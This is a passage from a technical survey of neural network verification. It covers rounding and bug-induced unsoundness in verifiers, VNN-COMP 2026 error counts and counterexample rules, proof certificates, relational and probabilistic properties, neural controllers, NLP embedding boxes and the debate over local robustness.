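This protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network whose two output scores are u and 0.0000001, where u is the output of a ReLU. They set the constants so that the ReLU's pre-activation never exceeds zero in exact arithmetic. The network should therefore always choose the second label, and CROWN certifies that it does. When the network runs, rounding can push the pre-activation slightly above zero, and the network chooses the first label. The attack worked on all five implementations. To keep the scores from looking suspiciously small, a final layer can multiply them by ten million, or several layers can each multiply them by ten.

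### When the verifier rounds

Suppose the margin on the small network is 2.006 − 1.004(a1 + a2). Its minimum on the square is 2.006 − 2.008 = −0.002, so the property is false. A verifier that rounds every number to three significant digits computes 2.01 − 1.00 × 2 = 0.01 and reports that the property holds. To stay sound, it has to use directed rounding, which here means rounding 2.006 down to 2.00 and 1.004 up to 1.01, and this gives a valid lower bound of −0.02.

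Real verifiers work with seven or sixteen digits instead of three, but an attacker can choose weights that make even sixteen too few. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) exploits rounding errors in a complete verifier's MILP solver to construct networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

Such a difference can arise if, for example, part of a network computes (x + 10^17) − 10^17 for some x between 0 and 1. The exact result is x, but in double precision, which has about sixteen digits, the result is 0. A solver that calculates in this order therefore misses x's effect on the output. If the deployed software combines the two large numbers first, its output depends on x.

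Errors also occur without an attacker. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave wrong results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify returned "not a number" for networks with some weights removed.

### When the verifier has a bug

An interval lower bound on 1.5 − a1 − a2 should subtract the largest value of each output, which is 2. If a program mistakenly subtracts the smallest value, 0, it returns a bound of 1.5 and reports the property as verified, even though the margin at the input (1, 0) is −0.5.

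A single test would expose this mistake, but others affect only an unusual combination of layers or a branch of the search that few problems reach. On hard instances, nobody has an independent way to know the right answer, so a false "holds" verdict goes unnoticed unless someone finds a counterexample.

Benchmarks with known answers can test whether a "verified" verdict is correct. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. Ordinary attacks miss the planted inputs, so a verifier has to start its proof procedure, which is the part under test. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In the version for *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every instance had a counterexample, so any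 answer of "holds" pointed to a bug. However, a developer who knows this can stop the tool from ever answering "holds" on the benchmark.

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark avoids this weakness by mixing true and false properties. It consists of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. Each formula is encoded as a network with one hidden layer, containing one ReLU per clause and two per variable, much as in the NP-hardness proof. A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses gives 700 ReLUs. Because the networks have no convolutions or further hidden layers, the benchmark would miss bugs in the code that handles those features.

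A verifier can also check its bounds while it runs. According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the results with the bounds it has computed. For example, if ACT had computed an upper bound of 0.7 for a1 on the small network, running the network on (1, 0) would reveal the error, because a1 is 1 there.

### Wrong answers at VNN-COMP 2026

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one.

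| Tool | Incorrect, or counterexample missing | Counterexamples credited | Proofs credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 0 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 998 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 695 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,007 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 759 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 355 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 898 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,182 | 1,982 |

Agate is an early implementation by one developer, David Shriver. He reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made them invalid and contributed to the poor result. The table is consistent with this explanation, since Agate received no credit for any counterexample. Most of its 955 errors are therefore probably failures to document a violation, which are much less dangerous than false proofs. NeuralSAT's 94 errors are likewise not necessarily all false proofs.

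SobolBox shows why a low error count is weak evidence of soundness. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and returns "holds" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition nevertheless credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors, because a wrong "holds" is normally detected only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. The organisers plan to explore using known answers as ground truth where they exist.

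A benchmark can expose false proofs only if some of its instances have counterexamples. The α,β-CROWN team removed nearly all such instances from its vision-transformer benchmark and warns that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. Partly to catch false proofs, the team kept some in its CIFAR-100 benchmark, where they make up about 18 per cent of the instances.

### Checking a counterexample

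Even a counterexample can be ambiguous if it lies close to the boundary. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, which can make a true property look false. Suppose the margin is 2.00005 − a1 − a2. Its minimum on the square is 0.00005, so the property holds. But if the organisers accept inputs up to 0.0001 outside the square, the input (1.0001, 0) counts as a counterexample, with a margin of −0.00015. Under those rules, one tool could correctly prove the property while another correctly refuted it.

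In 2026 the organisers allowed no tolerance on a counterexample's input. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes networks, and compared the output with the specification. If the output violated the property exactly, the organisers accepted the counterexample and deducted points from any tool that had answered "holds". If the output missed a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earned full points, but tools that had answered "holds" were not penalised.

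In the example, the input (1.0001, 0) is now invalid. A tool gets full points either for submitting (1, 0), where the margin is 0.00005, or for proving the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds. Using a fixed version of that program makes the verdict reproducible, but another program could still give a different verdict on the same borderline input.

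### Certificates for "holds"

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that proving a whole verifier correct is usually intractable, because verifiers are complex programs written for speed. TorchLean's interval evaluator has a machine-checked soundness proof, but it is a much simpler program. A more practical approach for a complete verifier is to record a proof of each answer that a small separate program can check.

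*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added such proofs to Marabou. The proofs use Farkas' lemma, a result closely related to duality. By this lemma, a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some nonnegative multiples of them add up to a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. Finding the multipliers requires solving a linear program, but they can then be checked with only multiplication and addition.

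For the small network with the constant 2.5, a counterexample would need a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5. Three cases cover the whole square, and each has a short certificate.

| Case | Equations in this case | Inequalities and their multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≤ 0 | a1 = 0 | 1 × (a2 ≤ 2) | a1 + a2 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = 0 | 1 × (x1 ≤ 1), 1 × (x2 ≤ 1) | a1 + a2 ≤ 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | a1 = x1 + x2, a2 = x1 − x2 | 2 × (x1 ≤ 1) | a1 + a2 ≤ 2 |

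Combining any of these sums with a1 + a2 ≥ 2.5 gives 2.5 ≤ 2. The complete proof is the search tree with a certificate at each leaf. The checker confirms that every split divides a case into z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 for some neuron, so the cases cover every input, and then does the arithmetic at the leaves. The bound a2 ≤ 2 in the first case needs its own justification. Isac and colleagues store such bounds in the tree as lemmas, which apply to the case where they appear and to all cases below it.

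The multipliers do not have to be exact. A leaf in the format of Isac and colleagues can give one number for each equation, and the checker adds up the equations with these weights and then applies the known bounds of the variables. Any weighted sum of true equations is true, so an inaccurate weight can make a proof fail but cannot make a false proof succeed, provided that the checker itself calculates exactly. In the last case, suppose rounding changes the weight of the second equation from 1 to 0.99. The sum is then

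a1 + 0.99·a2 = 1.99·x1 + 0.01·x2 ≤ 2.

Since a2 is at most 2, the left-hand side is at least 2.5 − 0.02 = 2.48, which is still a contradiction.

On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, recording proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7 per cent on average. Marabou produced proofs in almost all cases, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the original problem. The overhead is low, but these networks are small and Marabou relies mostly on the simplex method, which produces the multipliers with almost no extra computation. We can't infer from this figure how much recording proofs would slow a verifier that bounds thousands of cases on a graphics processor. The method also covers only piecewise linear activation functions, which excludes the sigmoid and tanh.

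### Who checks the checker

Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating point, so it can also make rounding errors. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover and exact arithmetic. Exact checking is slower, so this checker has several modes that trade reliability against speed.

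*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) contains a machine-checked proof that a certificate of the required form rules out every counterexample. Marabou produces certificates in a different form, and the proof that they can be converted is pen-and-paper rather than machine-checked. A user therefore has to trust Imandra, the conversion step and the translation of the original problem, instead of an entire verifier.

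That translation is a source of error, and a correct proof of the wrong query does not establish the intended property. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of the VNN-LIB property format had no precise syntax and no standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different languages. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and comes with ready-made parsers.

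### The size of proofs

A proof of this kind needs a certificate for every leaf, and the number of leaves can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. For a network with 300 ReLUs, storing one double-precision number per ReLU takes 2.4 kilobytes per leaf, so a million leaves would take 2.4 gigabytes. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, say that proof production also slows verifiers, because they must switch off optimisations that the proof format does not support.

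Their remedy is to prove the property for a smaller network and to prove separately that the result carries over to the original. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, builds the smaller network by merging neurons with similar ranges. Suppose two neurons always output between 0.4 and 0.5 and feed the next neuron with weights 3 and −2. Together they contribute between 0.2 and 0.7, so CORA can delete both and add the interval [0.2, 0.7] to the next neuron's constant. The smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original, so a property that holds for the smaller network also holds for the original.

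The algorithm first verifies the smaller network without recording anything and produces a proof only if this succeeds. If it finds a counterexample that does not hold for the original network, it restores some detail and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter proofs, but they describe the work as preliminary and leave the evaluation for later. The gain will depend on how many neurons the algorithm can merge before the intervals become too wide.

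Researchers, including Hai Duong and colleagues in the NeuralSAT group, are also working on proofs for other tools. In the long term, the VNN-COMP organisers want to require a proof for every "holds" verdict.

### Covering the deployed network

Certificates protect against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but they still apply to a network computed in exact arithmetic. To cover the software that actually runs the network, the verifier must allow for that software's rounding errors. DeepZ and DeepPoly do this with directed rounding. Jia and Rinard point out that the result holds only for software that computes each weighted sum directly, not for the Winograd method or lower-precision hardware, so they recommend that developers state which implementations their proofs cover.

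PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when the tool runs on a CPU. At VNN-COMP 2026, PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU, which its developers use to scale to large networks. A user who wants floating-point soundness may therefore have to give up the GPU's speed.

Exact rational arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier. Jia and Rinard doubt that it would be fast enough for the amount of computation required, and they know of no deep-learning library that runs networks in exact arithmetic. Quantised networks, whose weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, are more promising. If every product is a multiple of 0.01 and the software's total error is below 0.005, rounding each sum to the nearest 0.01 restores the exact value, so the verifier and the software agree. But such networks can be hard to verify, as the results on the traffic-sign benchmark showed.

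For other networks, verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not solve the problem, Jia and Rinard argue, because nothing guarantees that the reserve is large enough. A reserve in the margin does work if one can prove a bound on the error. If the software's margin differs from the exact one by at most E for every input in the set, a minimum exact margin above E proves the property for the software as well. With E = 0.001, the small network's minimum of 0.5 is enough. The network that Jia and Rinard built to mislead CROWN would fail this test, because its rounding errors exceed its margin, and multiplying the scores by ten million enlarges both by the same factor.

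## Which properties can be stated and what they show

Even a verdict that covers the deployed software applies only to the property checked. So far this has mostly been local robustness, which compares every input in a box with one fixed image. Many other useful properties compare two runs, with neither input fixed in advance.

### Properties that compare several runs

| Property | How the inputs are linked | What the outputs must satisfy |
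|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | One coordinate is larger in the second run, and the others are equal | The second output is at least as large |
| Fairness | Two applicants differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex | The decision is the same |
| Equivalence | Two networks, such as an original and a compressed version, receive the same input | The outputs differ by at most δ |
| Global robustness | Any two inputs in a region differ by at most ε | The outputs differ by at most δ |

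Encoding any of these properties requires a copy of the network for each run, constraints that link the inputs, and a margin computed from both outputs. The constraints are still linear, so a complete verifier for ReLU networks can decide all four properties. But two copies have twice as many unstable neurons, so the worst case rises from 2^U to 4^U activation patterns.

A proof of such a property can show less than the property's name suggests. For example, a network can pass this fairness test and still discriminate by ethnicity if it relies on postcodes that correlate with ethnicity.

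### Monotonicity with two copies

In the small network, let s = a1 + a2. We want to prove that raising x1 while x2 stays fixed never lowers s. We mark the second copy with primes and link the inputs by

−1 ≤ x1 ≤ x1′ ≤ 1 and x2′ = x2.

Let D = s′ − s. Two equal inputs give D = 0, which our convention counts as a violation, so we allow a tolerance of 0.1 and prove that D + 0.1 is positive.

Bounding each copy separately fails badly. Since s and s′ each range from 0 to 2, we can conclude only that D ≥ −2. Reaching −2 would require x1 = 1 in the first copy and x1′ ≤ 0 in the second, which violates the constraint x1 ≤ x1′.

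Adding the link to a linear program doesn't help here. Suppose both copies receive the input (0, 0). The triangle relaxation lets both neurons output 1 in the first copy and 0 in the second, so it still allows D = −2, even though the two runs are identical.

Bounding the differences between the copies solves this. Let Δ denote the value in the second copy minus the value in the first, so Δz1 = z1′ − z1. Both Δz1 and Δz2 equal x1′ − x1, which is never negative. Since a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, Δa1 and Δa2 are not negative either. Hence D ≥ 0, which proves the property without any splits.

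### Splitting on a difference

The argument was easy because we knew the sign of each difference. In global robustness, either input may be the larger. Take ε = 0.1, so that Δz1 and Δz2 both lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The true Δa always lies between 0 and Δz. A linear relaxation has to enclose both signs at once, and its upper line is

Δa ≤ 0.5(Δz + 0.2).

Adding the lines for both neurons shows that s changes by at most 0.3. If we split on the signs of Δz1 and Δz2, the bound falls to the exact value, 0.2.

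*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* presents SABRE, a verifier that builds on this idea and uses a version of the BaBSR score to choose which difference to split. SABRE is incomplete because Δa can still lie anywhere between 0 and Δz after a split, so some error remains even when the sign of every difference is known.

The experiments cover global robustness on 817 instances, with networks of up to 9,518 neurons. Each instance first went to RaVeN, an earlier method that bounds differences without splitting. The last two columns count what splitting added.

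| Networks | Instances | RaVeN alone | Added by splitting neurons | Added by splitting differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 230 | 42 | 9 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 31 | 27 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 23 | 8 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 158 | 10 | 31 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 9 | 23 | 33 |

Splitting differences added about twice as many solved instances overall as splitting neurons, but it did worse on the photographs. The shortfall came from the smallest ε, 1/256, where it solved 5 instances and splitting neurons solved 16. At 3/256, it solved 8 and splitting neurons solved 4.

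Even with SABRE, about 60 per cent of the instances remained open. For the digits and photographs, "global" meant only within a box of radius at most 12/256 around one image, so a proof does not apply to most of the input space.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's property format, could not express the monotonicity property above because it allowed only one application of one network. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also lacked linear arithmetic constraints, so it could not state x1 ≤ x1′. A user could merge the two copies into one larger network, but had to build the constraint between their inputs into that network as well.

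In VNN-LIB 2.0, a specification can declare several networks, state their types and use nonlinear operations, such as limiting a sum of squares to describe a Euclidean ball. Every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had a 2.0 version, and some in the extended track were available only in 2.0. The tools could read most of these files and used version 1.0 when a file contained a construct they did not support. The organisers hope to drop the old format next year.

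### A network as a controller

When a network steers a vehicle, its output affects its next input, so a proof about the network alone cannot show where the vehicle ends up. Suppose the state is a single number x, the controller computes u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x, and each time step replaces x with x + 0.5u. The state halves at every step, so if it starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

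A verifier that bounds the controller separately uses only the fact that x and u each lie between −1 and 1. It computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for the next state, and after ten steps the computed range has grown to about ±58. As in the monotonicity example, the error comes from ignoring that two quantities depend on the same input.

CLIPPER, described earlier, combines the controller and the equations of motion in one graph and keeps this dependence. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on 12 instances from a 2025 competition for neural controllers. In each instance, the property to prove is that every trajectory reaches a goal while avoiding unsafe states. Four of these properties are false. Of the eight true ones, CLIPPER proved six and CORA, the next best tool, proved five. None of the six tools proved the remaining two, which involve a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft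 docking.

CLIPPER took 79 seconds for 50 steps of a unicycle model, while an older MILP-based tool took over an hour. CORA took 13 seconds, probably because its zonotopes follow a rotating set of states, while CLIPPER reports boxes.

The proofs apply to a model that advances in discrete time steps. They do not cover what happens between steps, or a real vehicle whose motion differs from the equations by more than the disturbance included in the model.

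### Properties that hold with high probability

Some properties fail in the worst case but hold for most inputs. The altered network, with margin 1.5 − a1 − a2, has counterexamples such as (1, 0). If the inputs are uniformly distributed over the square, we can still ask whether the margin is positive with probability at least 0.85.

Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, answer such questions by splitting neurons. For the altered network, linear bound propagation gives

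−0.5 − x1 ≤ m ≤ 1.5 − 2·x1.

The lower function is positive when x1 is below −0.5, which covers a quarter of the square. The upper function is positive when x1 is below 0.75, which covers 87.5 per cent. The probability therefore lies between 0.25 and 0.875. This refutes a threshold of 0.95 but does not settle whether the probability reaches 0.85. The algorithm then splits a neuron, bounds the probability for each case, and adds the results. With both neurons fixed, the margin is linear in each of the four triangles and the probabilities add up to 0.859, so the property holds for the 0.85 threshold.

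In the experiments, the inputs were images with Gaussian noise, the threshold was 0.95 and the time limit was 120 seconds. On a digit network with six hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, the better version of the method settled 93 per cent of the instances, while the method of Boetius and colleagues, which splits input ranges, settled 10 per cent. On the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, the better version settled 48 per cent and the method of Boetius and colleagues settled 92 per cent. Deterministic verifiers show the same pattern.

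The theory gives an exact guarantee, but Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by sampling, nearly always with confidence above 99.99 per cent, so in practice the certificates are statistical. They also depend on the assumed distribution, but an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

### Sentences and the boxes around them

When a verifier proves a property over a box of image inputs, every point in the box is at least a picture. For text, a language model maps each sentence to a point, called its embedding, and the verifier proves a property over a box in the embedding space. Most points in that box match no sentence, and nobody can invert the embedding to list the sentences that do fall inside.

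In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured this embedding gap using two classifiers, both as small as the competition's safeNLP classifier. One recognises users who ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. The researchers generated misspelt and reworded versions of the training sentences and counted how many fell inside a box. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, to attempt the proofs.

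| Classifier | Boxes | Boxes proved | New sentences inside a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Drawn around word-level changes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Radius 0.005 around each sentence | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Radius 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
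| Medical queries | Drawn around machine-made rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

On the medical queries, the smallest boxes were almost all verified but contained only 10 of 11,209 new sentences. Boxes drawn around actual rewordings did much better, and Marabou, a complete verifier, raised the share proved from 50.09 to 61.57 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the boxes drawn around rewordings, because the test sentences came from the same kinds of rewording. The last column also counts boxes that ERAN could not prove, so it overstates how many sentences are covered by a proof.

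A box can also contain sentences with the wrong meaning. A language model asked to rephrase a user's message asking whether a chatbot was human produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" If the embedding of this sentence lies in a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly label it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

### What holds the field back

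Albarghouthi considers specification harder than verification. Cordeiro and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, argue that the languages for stating properties hold the field back. Each view is right for different properties. It is easy to say in words that a house price should not fall as the floor area grows, but the standard format could not express this until 2026. No format will help with "brake for every pedestrian", because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The lack of a definition seems a more serious problem than the limits of the format, since VNN-LIB 2.0 has already removed many of those limits.

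### The dispute over local robustness

Local robustness became popular partly because it needs no definition of a 7, only one labelled picture and a radius. Critics argue that proofs about small perturbations miss the failures that matter. For example, moving a white digit on a black background by one pixel changes some pixels from 0 to 1, which is ten times the usual radius of 0.1, so the proof does not cover the shifted image. Robustness also does not imply accuracy, since a classifier that labels every image "7" is perfectly robust.

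The critics' best evidence is the loss of accuracy. Kaulen's CNN-7 for a radius of 8/255 misclassifies 43 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test photographs, while ordinary networks misclassify fewer than 5 per cent. Unless attacks are common, a user of the certified network will see more errors than a user of an ordinary one.

Defenders can point to properties with meaningful input sets, such as the aircraft properties, which cover whole ranges of distance, speed and heading. Every point in those ranges describes a possible encounter. This coverage matters for certification because an aviation authority has to judge equipment over a declared range of conditions, and test flights can only sample that range. Ladner and colleagues consider formal guarantees essential for certification in safety-critical applications. But each aircraft property concerns a single piece of advice. Showing that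 two aircraft stay apart requires a proof that accounts for the dynamics, as in CLIPPER's benchmarks.

Generative models can describe realistic changes to an image. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which sets the distance to the vehicle ahead, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network and checks the estimate over a range of scenes. This is the image-generator benchmark on which α,β-CROWN left only one instance unresolved. Such a proof covers only images the generator can draw, which may differ from what a camera records.

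This evidence supports verification well, but it gives weaker support to proofs about pixel noise, because the strongest examples use other input sets. Proofs about pixel noise are most useful where an attacker can alter pixels slightly, and for measuring how much an attack such as PGD misses.

### What 200 proofs say about the next image

Suppose a verifier proves that a digit classifier is robust within radius 0.1 of each of 200 correctly classified test images. The proofs cover infinitely many inputs, but they imply nothing about images outside those 200 regions. A new image will almost certainly fall outside them, because two handwritten digits nearly always differ by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel.

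If the 200 images are a random sample of those the classifier will be given, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that it is correct and provably robust on at least 98.5 per cent of future images. If the verifier had succeeded on only 180 of the 200, the share would be between about 85 and 94 per cent. We would need about three million images without a failure to support a failure rate below one in a million. These figures no longer apply if the camera or the population of writers changes.

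One can also run the verifier on a new image when it arrives. A proof then shows that the classifier gives the same answer throughout the box around that image, but not that the answer is right, because nobody has labelled the image yet.
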